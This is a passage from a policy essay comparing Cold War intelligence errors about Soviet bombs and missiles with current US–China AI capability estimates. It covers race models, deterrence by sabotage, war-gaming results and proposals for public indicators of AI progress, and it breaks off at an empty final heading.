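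Evidence of the error came on 3 September 1949, when an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The dust set off the detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 all had natural causes. Further flights and laboratory tests confirmed the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb had been only a few months off. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest possible date in the forecast. Counting from the most probable date, the error was nearly four years. Air Force intelligence then overestimated Soviet capability, judging in October 1949 that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. Even at the end of 1951, the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs.

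### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies soon forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962. In a chapter of *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces that number to an earlier mistake about bombers.

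At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American observers counted 28 heavy bombers. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and by 1956 the agencies were predicting a force of 500. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* suggests that the same ten aircraft had flown past repeatedly, though Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this. CIA economists later found bomber tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, which meant that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast fell sharply, and in Kaplan's account the Air Force then reused the figure of 500 for its missile forecast.

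The table compares two later sets of forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | About 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | About 100 | 38 |
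| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, now published by the State Department, describes its judgement of Soviet goals as the critical one. Analysts inferred those goals partly by calculating how many missiles Soviet planners would need to attack American bases. They had little other evidence. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

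Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 further missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by August the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that there was no crash programme, but it still thought the Soviets could have up to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. CIA analysts calculated that a large deployment would need up to half a million construction workers, and could not explain why they saw no trace of them. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and a CIA paper that June stated this as fact.

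Khrushchev's claims of Soviet strength benefited several Americans as well as Khrushchev himself. The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was preparing to run for president and made the missile gap one of his main themes.

Satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They also worked out that the Soviets had so few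 because their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and they were waiting for a smaller one. The agencies' new forecast for mid-1963 was right.

The agencies also found that they had underestimated the Soviet force of medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe but not the United States. They had expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers, but now thought it already had 250 to 300 and would soon have 350 to 450. American analysts had concentrated on the missiles that threatened the United States, though Soviet planners had put more of their effort into those that could reach Europe.

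### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics replied that the commission's 793-page report contained no evidence for this and mentioned AGI only where it recommended building it. They also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set fairly ordinary industrial targets, including an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. Some critics compared the affair to the missile gap.

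The commission told The Washington Times (2025) that it had studied the Chinese Communist Party's actions and that AGI was clearly at the top of its members' lists. It votes on recommendations in secret, so outsiders can't see how each member reached that view. There is also a case for the programme even if China is not racing, because the United States might want to build AGI first if it would give a country a decisive advantage. But that argument is about AGI's effects and doesn't support Helberg's claim about China.

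DeepSeek's release of its R1 model two months later showed that a Chinese company was closer to the frontier than many Americans had thought, but not that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. The commission could have cited Chinese press profiles, which had described DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI since 2023, but these were evidence of one company's ambition rather than a national programme. The critics showed that the commission had not supported its claim, but they did not prove the claim false.

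R1 also surprised people who had estimated the gap correctly. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said at a conference that before the company released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about that time, but OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to do so.

### Kimi K3

Axios wrote in July 2026 that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited the price of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the model's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. A week later the British and American testing institutes found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking.

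The Axios article was right about the market, because K3 was good and cheap enough to put pressure on American companies' prices, and a hacking test has no bearing on that. It was wrong to claim that the lead had gone, because Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, which doesn't test whether a model can break into a network or solve a research problem. The hacking result was also narrow, and does not show that K3 was equally far behind in everything else. Axios did mention that American companies were preparing stronger models and that K3 might owe something to distillation and smuggled chips, but only well below the headline.

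In *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, an analysis for The Washington Post that week, Duncan reported that experts still thought OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead in raw power. The analysis also described how Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, tried to use commercial AI tools to defend itself against hackers. The tools' safeguards hindered this work, so the company turned to a Chinese model instead. The incident helps to explain the disagreement, because a less capable model can be more useful to a customer who is allowed to use all of its abilities.

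American officials had also delayed the public release of the newest American models by several weeks because they feared hackers would use them. The delay made the gap between released models look smaller without any progress in China.

### How to recognise the errors

Estimates can err in either direction when analysts assume that a rival thinks as they do, a mistake known in intelligence work as mirror-imaging. In 1947 the Americans assumed that the Soviets would follow the Manhattan Project's timetable, so their forecast for a Soviet atomic bomb was too late. In 1960 they assumed that Soviet planners wanted the missile force an American planner would have wanted, so their estimate of that force was too high. An analyst can check for this error by setting aside everything in an estimate that came from the rival's country. If the main number hardly changes, it mostly describes the estimator's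 own country. Another State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* acknowledged relying considerably on "US analogy" for the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

**Planning for the worst case.** A military has good reason to prepare for the strongest force a rival might have, but it is a mistake to repeat that figure as a forecast. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators accused the administration of changing the yardstick. The sign of this error is the word "could" with no probability attached. China could have a secret model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, for example, but a forecast also needs to estimate how likely that is.

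**Observers can mistake the visible part for the whole.** In 1957 Americans could see the Soviets testing rockets but not whether they were deploying them. K3's rankings were visible within hours, while tests of its hacking ability took a week. In both cases people drew a much broader conclusion than the measurements supported. Restating the claim as what was measured usually exposes the problem. For example, "K3 leads in front-end coding" is accurate but would not have alarmed many people in Washington.

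**Over-reacting to one release.** People changed their estimates within days of the 1955 air display, Sputnik and K3. A large change is sometimes justified, as it was after the Soviet bomb test. It is suspect when it comes before any independent test, or when the person making it can't name a result that would have moved their estimate the other way.

**Institutional interest.** In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and so had an interest in a low figure, but even their forecast was more than double the true number. An agency's interest is therefore a reason to check its estimate, but not enough to reject it. It is a stronger sign of bias when people keep a conclusion after losing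 the evidence for it, as when the 500 bombers became 500 missiles. The Air Force also held out in September 1961, after the satellite photographs had persuaded every other agency.

The political scientist Robert Jervis offered a more general explanation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, and that this is often sensible, because nobody could hold any view for long if every odd report overturned it. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he found that American analysts who wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had relied too much on what seemed plausible and had been far too certain. The treatment of the Bitterfeld calcium closely fits his account, because the analysts already believed there was a uranium shortage and so took evidence of a large programme as a sign that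 it was failing.

Houghton's work also shows why these errors are easier to see afterwards, since the same reasoning often gives the right answer. During the war American intelligence dismissed the possibility of a Japanese atomic bomb because, he reports, Japan seemed to lack the raw materials, the industry and enough physicists. That judgement was correct, although it resembled the one that failed in 1949. The signs above can show where an estimate needs better evidence, but not whether it is wrong.

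### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The belief in a missile gap ended because launchers are large, stay in one place and can be counted. To show that the Soviets did not have hundreds of them, the Americans had to photograph most of the places where they might be, and by September 1961 they thought they had good coverage of more than half. AI models can't be photographed and counted this way, and a finished model leaves nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet test.

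AI is easier to judge in one way, because anyone can download K3 and test it, whereas no American had seen a Soviet intercontinental missile up close when the agencies made their forecasts. But the test results are harder to draw a conclusion from. A forecast of at least 140 launchers is plainly wrong if there are four, while people who have seen every score can still disagree about whether a lead has "gone".

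The biggest difference between missiles and AI models is that models can be copied. Each new Soviet missile took months of work, but a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies if it has the chips, and its rivals can run them too if it releases the weights. Theft would also matter more. Soviet spies sped up their country's atomic bomb by a year or two, but it still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors. An estimate that China was eight months behind could become wrong in a day if its government stole the weights of the best American model, because it would then need only enough chips to run it.

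## What a wrong estimate does to a race

Knowing how advanced a rival is could make a race safer or more dangerous. It could correct overestimates like those the United States made of Germany's atomic programme and Soviet missiles, which both contributed to American build-ups. But a country that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, and in AI that may mean skipping safety work. Formal models of technology races differ on which effect is stronger.

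### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

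A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The model has three information conditions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, they work out as follows:

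- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own.** Both teams choose complete safety, because cutting precautions adds too little to an even chance of winning.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team chooses s = c/2. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so they can afford more precautions.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions.

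Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 25 percent if each knows only its own, and 70 percent if each knows both. If the second team's capability is 0.4 instead, full knowledge reduces the chance from 25 percent to zero, because the leader can see that it has nothing to fear. Full knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. The table gives averages over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas.

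| Race | No knowledge | Own capability only | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger rises with knowledge, but they acknowledge the exception in the third row. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. In the last row, knowledge hardly matters, because five teams put so much pressure on each other that the race is dangerous anyway. That row may be the most relevant to AI, since around ten companies are competing.

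In 2013 it was reasonable to say that AI researchers didn't know how close they were to success. Companies can now test their own models, so the first column no longer describes anyone, and the useful comparison is between the last two.

### What luck changes

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but let luck affect the result:

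chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the model becomes Armstrong's. Suppose two states are equally capable, and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own. The reckless state wins 73 percent of the time if m is 1, and 99.8 percent of the time if m is 6.

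States gain less from recklessness when luck plays a larger part in who wins. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the model gives a safety level of 2 / (m × e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and a higher m means luck matters less. With an enmity of 1, they take every precaution if m is 2 or less, half if m is 4 and almost none if m is 100. The assumption about luck explains most of the disagreement between the two models, because Armstrong and colleagues looked only at the extreme case, in which the smallest advantage decides the race.

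In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge when the race's decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above it. The added danger above 6 may not be large, since Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent under both full and partial knowledge for an infinitely decisive race with the same values.

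Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one or is nearly finished, and low when researchers don't yet know what will work. AI fits both descriptions. Companies can predict some of the gains from more computing power, but o1, R1 and Claude Mythos Preview all surprised well-informed outsiders. Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI or for any other race.

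The article illustrates its argument with four historical cases. After Sputnik, for instance, the United States could see that the Soviet Union was close, and rushed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not race to match it. These cases show the mechanisms are plausible, but one example for each combination of gap and secrecy isn't enough to test the model.

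The article also considers a race in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the whole burden of them but gets only part of the benefit. This version fits AI better, because American and Chinese companies both release powerful models whichever country is ahead.

Both models assume a single prize, so they fit ordinary competition between AI companies poorly. They fit better if governments believe that the first country to reach some threshold will stay ahead for good. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) identify this belief as what would drive an all-out race. The belief could have that effect even if it were false.

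### When ignorance leads to war

A wrong estimate can lead to war as well as racing. As Fearon's example of dividing $100 showed, two sides that are both too sure of winning can reject a deal that would leave them both better off than war.

When p and r are the chances of victory that each side gives itself, and costs are shares of the prize, no deal can satisfy both if:

p + r − 1 > the two sides' combined costs

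Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own country's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certainly" means 95 percent and each side's costs are a fifth of the prize, the two estimates of Russia's chances differ by 0.45, which is more than the combined costs of 0.40, so there is no deal. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew much more about its own army's training and reforms. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had said its army was good, and proving it by explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

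An AI developer has a similar problem, since a rival allowed to test its model may learn to copy it or defend against it. Costly signals partly solve this, but Fearon warns that the most convincing ones, such as mobilising troops, can raise the risk of war.

Better information would not prevent every war. In Fearon's second explanation, both sides know everything but can't trust each other to keep a bargain. A state about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem, even more than private information, creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work). A clear view of the rival could then make war more likely, because the weaker state would know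 how little time it had to act before its rival became much stronger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence as a way to live with this danger. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country permanent dominance, and think the threat could stop such projects from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and, in the worst case, escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

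Nuclear deterrence works after an attack, because the victim can retaliate. Sabotage has to work beforehand, so it depends on timing:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time left before the rival succeeds

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such an arrangement could be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. The record of 2026 is mixed by that standard. A Chinese government without its own sources would have learned of Mythos Preview at least six weeks late. The arrangement could withstand that delay if the dangerous stage lasts a year, but not if it lasts a month.

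AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold, makes the fullest case against relying on observation:

- States can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested.
- Progress may come too quickly for spies to report and leaders to respond.
- Many laboratories on many sites are doing the work, so there is no single project to watch.
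- The spying needed to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, and may provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent.

Arnold also considers two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and order an attack on a project that doesn't exist. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. China would also have good reason to make its progress look slower than it was.

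False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would notice a real project 90 percent of the time and mistake ordinary work for such a project 5 percent of the time. An alarm would then have only about a 27 percent chance of being real.

Other critics doubt that states could agree on what to look for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and can't be monitored. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the arrangement would also become dangerously unstable if AI projects could withstand hacking and other covert sabotage, because missiles would be the only threat left.

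Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. That is true, but it doesn't show that their proposals would work when visibility is poor. Their other answers address the objections more directly:

- **Speed.** Most projections give months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.
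- **Visibility.** Security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can find out what they are doing.
- **Red lines.** Vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them.
- **False alarms.** States can start with minor sabotage and escalate gradually, so an early mistake need not start a war.

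The last answer is the strongest, although a slow escalation uses up the time the first answer relies on. The second may not remain true, because companies have good reason to improve their security.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is AI that does AI research without human involvement. An observer in Beijing watching for this in autumn 2026 could have read Google's conflicting statements about AI's role in its research and METR's estimate for Anthropic, but could not have told from either how close anyone was to the line.

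Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate and gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would respond with serious sabotage and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for China to notice, and thinks a more likely failure is that Chinese officials see the progress but don't believe that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

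Some researchers want to make the estimate matter less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats, and Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience. If a country could survive its rival reaching superintelligence first, it could also survive misjudging the gap by several months.

### What simulation games found

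No such crisis has happened, so researchers have tried to simulate one. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

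Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves in the games. This may help explain why several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. When one side did pull ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players also made agreements to slow down, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. The facilitators became much more worried about direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games.

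The games suggest that spying keeps a race close without making the players feel safe. But the findings come from structured interviews with the three lead facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The designers also built the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the racing and catastrophes are unsurprising. Players also don't have to live with the results of a war they start in a game. To find out whether better information prevents escalation, the researchers would have to run many games with the same rules and vary only what the players could see. Even then, they couldn't use the results to estimate how likely a real war is.

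### If a country overestimates its rival

Both race models assume that whatever states know is true, but Armstrong's can be extended to include wrong estimates. Suppose enmity is again 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8 but believes it is ahead by only 0.3. It chooses a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 70 percent, and it gains nothing because it would have won anyway. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had helped start American work on the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

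The effect is less clear when the country that is behind overestimates the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so Chinese leaders who overestimated the American lead might be more patient. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high.

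Some evidence suggests that pressure from a close rival does not always override safety concerns. In summer 2026, American officials delayed new American models by several weeks over fears about hacking, even though Chinese models were visibly catching up. In the simulation games, by contrast, companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

Officials who overestimate China's AI progress can reach opposite conclusions about export controls. One may decide that the controls have failed and should be lifted, and another that they were too weak and should be tightened. Trump first reacted to Kimi K3 by threatening more restrictions. If China was further behind than it looked, new restrictions would address a smaller problem than Washington thought and add to Chinese leaders' fear of permanent inferiority.

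A mistake about a rival's intentions can make negotiations fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. A false report that China has a crash programme could therefore lead the US to start a race that neither state wanted. Accurate benchmark scores would not correct that mistake, because they measure how good China's models are, not what its government plans to do.

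### If a country underestimates its rival

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks its lead is at least 1, so it takes every precaution. A rival that knows the true gap can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7, which makes the chance of disaster a little over 30 percent. Had the leader known how close the rival was, the chance would have been 70 percent. In this model, the leader's mistake makes a disaster less likely but also makes it lose the race, so an AI safety researcher and a general could reasonably disagree about whether to correct it.

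The benefit of underestimating a rival lasts only until the leader discovers its mistake. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given low priority to launching an American satellite quickly. Two months after the Soviet launch, the Americans tried to launch a satellite of their own and failed. An AI company that reacted to a surprise in the same way would cut its testing just when its models were most capable.

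Underestimating China also makes export controls look more effective than they are. Officials who believe that China is a year behind have little reason to look for smuggled chips or rented data centres abroad, and may feel safe approving more sales. When they discover the error, they can't easily tell whether the controls never worked or stopped working recently.

A wrong estimate may do the most harm to negotiations. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, perhaps because a leader far ahead sees no need to share and one barely ahead thinks sharing is risky. An American government that underestimated China might therefore refuse a deal while one was possible, and learn the true gap only once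 it was too small for a deal to work.

Russia made a similar mistake before 1904, when it turned down repeated Japanese offers because it thought Japan was too weak to fight. The danger is greater if both sides underestimate each other. Chinese leaders who judge by released models may underestimate what American companies have in private, while American leaders may assume that a shortage of chips will keep China behind. Each government would then expect to do better without an agreement, and might reject terms that both would have accepted if they had known the other's real strength.

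## Designing better public indicators

A public indicator of AI progress would be most useful if it came out regularly and both governments could check it. It could make errors as large as the missile gap less likely, though the race models give conflicting results on whether a clearer view of a rival makes a race safer. As of late 2026, the figures published regularly cover only released models. Most information about internal models is either confidential or comes from American companies.

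### What a useful indicator must do

1. It has to cover internal models as well as released ones. Otherwise a company can change the apparent gap just by delaying a launch.
2. It has to resist training to the test.
3. Both sides have to be able to check it, because neither government will trust a figure just because the other one publishes it.
4. It has to keep up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual figure soon describes the past.
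5. It should reveal little that would help a rival copy or steal a model.

The requirements for a good public indicator conflict. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores, as with CAISI's PortBench. Negotiators most need to know about internal models, but the details of those models are also the most useful to a rival.

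### Private tests and regular lag estimates

A held-out test suite run by a neutral body would be the simplest improvement. Parts of one exist. The ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, keeps some of its ARC-AGI puzzles private. CAISI has written its own private test, and in China, CAICT runs a benchmark programme called Fangsheng. But no suite has the approval of both governments.

Testing a closed model exposes the questions to its developer, so the tester should use each set only once. If a question cost $500 to write and check, which is a guess, four sets of 400 questions a year would cost $800,000, far less than training a frontier model. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, but the tester can check this by running the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4, on every set. Because the model doesn't change, a fall in its score means the questions have become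 harder.

Epoch AI and CAISI already publish estimates of the lag along with their methods, so a quarterly estimate would mostly need a timetable. CAISI publishes an estimate when it tests a notable Chinese model, and Epoch has published several kinds of comparison at different times. A quarterly figure would be easier to follow if it always used the same rule for measuring the lag. It should also include the result under a second rule, since the choice of rule can change the estimate by months. Such estimates reveal no secrets, but they can't cover internal models.

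### Reporting internal models to regulators

Three sets of rules deal with models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from this internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, has related requirements, as does the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

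In 2026 work for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a single reporting standard meant to satisfy all three. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the report would argue that this use was safe. It would generally need to cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. Some of its contents, mainly indicators of the threat from a company's own staff, would go to regulators but not to the public.

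The date of each report could be more useful to an analyst than its contents. If companies had to announce within days that they had started using a substantially more capable model, outsiders could calculate how long they held it back before release without learning how it worked. Such a rule would have revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks early. But California's public records law exempts the summaries companies submit. The summaries also describe risks and safeguards, and have no common scale for comparing different companies' models.

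These rules would also produce very little information about China. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of that and Kimi K3 between a tenth and a fifth, though these estimates leave out reinforcement learning. No Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign the European code. China has a registration system for chatbots and similar services, but its 2023 rules exempt models that a company has not offered to the public.

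### Letting outsiders test internal models

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The arrangement worked as follows:

- METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also told it about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and trends in the pace of progress.
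- METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information about itself METR could publish.
- The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval.
- A company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the release of its own information.
- The exercise covered whatever models the companies had at the time instead of waiting for a release. METR tentatively planned a similar one for late 2026.

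METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. The testing period included the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, so an exercise like this can cover a model before outsiders know it exists.

In return, companies could leave silently, so readers can't infer anything from the absence of a fifth company, which may have refused, withdrawn or never been invited. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it relies on good relations with companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central.

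Most importantly for the US–China gap, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, and an indicator of the gap is such a comparison. Extending the scheme to Chinese developers would therefore mean dropping a protection that may have helped persuade the American companies to take part. Beijing would also have to trust an American organisation's conclusions or get its own tester into American companies.

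### Research automation and large training runs

Measures of how far AI automates AI research could give early warning that a country was about to pull ahead. The figures that METR and the leading American developers published in autumn 2026 used different units, and a public indicator would have to use one of those units for everyone. The speed at which models improve is probably the best choice, because a company could say that its models were improving twice as fast as two years earlier without revealing why. But outsiders couldn't check the claim without access to the internal models.

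Training runs are easier to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described four ways to make AI development more visible:

- estimating developers' abilities from public information about their computing power
- requiring developers and cloud companies to report the computing used for training
- keeping an international register of AI chips
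- monitoring what kind of work chips are doing without exposing the data they process

They argued that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, partly because only a few companies can make the chips. They also warned that monitoring it could leak strategic and commercial secrets.

The United States briefly required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A shared US–China rule would need a threshold closer to the European one, because a threshold near 10²⁶ would cover the leading American companies but miss the Chinese ones.

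Even full disclosure of training runs would be only a rough guide to a model's ability. If Moonshot really gets 2.5 times as much from its computing power with K3 as with K2, a count of training operations would not show that gain.

| Proposal | Covers internal models | Resists training to the test | Both sides can check it | Speed | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral held-out tests | If developers agree | Yes, with new questions | Partly | Quarterly or faster | Little |
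| Regular lag estimates | No | Depends on the tests | Yes, on public tests | Quarterly | Almost nothing |
| Internal-use reports | Yes | No test involved | No | Quarterly, or with each major model | Little, if confidential |
| Outside testing on METR's terms | Yes | Mostly | No | Perhaps twice a year | Little, after redaction |
| Research automation | Indirectly | No, if companies choose the tasks | No | Monthly | The pace of progress |
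| Training-run disclosure | Yes | No test involved | Partly, from satellite images | Quarterly | Scale of computing power |

### Multilateral bodies

The international network of AI institutes, founded in 2024, brings together government testers from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries. China is not a member, although several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to these institutes in 2025.

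*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American AI safety institutes know into three groups. They could share testing standards, software and definitions of an AI incident by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model is out, its test results. They should not routinely share test results or model access before a release, because leaks could damage companies' trust in the institutes and help geopolitical competitors. An indicator of progress on companies' most advanced unreleased models would need information from this last group, which Thurnherr advised against routinely sharing even within a network made up largely of American allies.

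The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, involves China more fully. China was one of about 30 countries that nominated an expert to advise on the first edition, published in January 2025. But the report reviews published research and doesn't test models. Its editors began issuing shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

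The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and produce an annual summary. China supports the UN's role in AI, but the United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026. The panel's mandate excludes military matters. The panel could give some legitimacy to a method of measuring AI progress, but it cannot make a company give outsiders access to an internal model.

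### The official US–China talks of 2026

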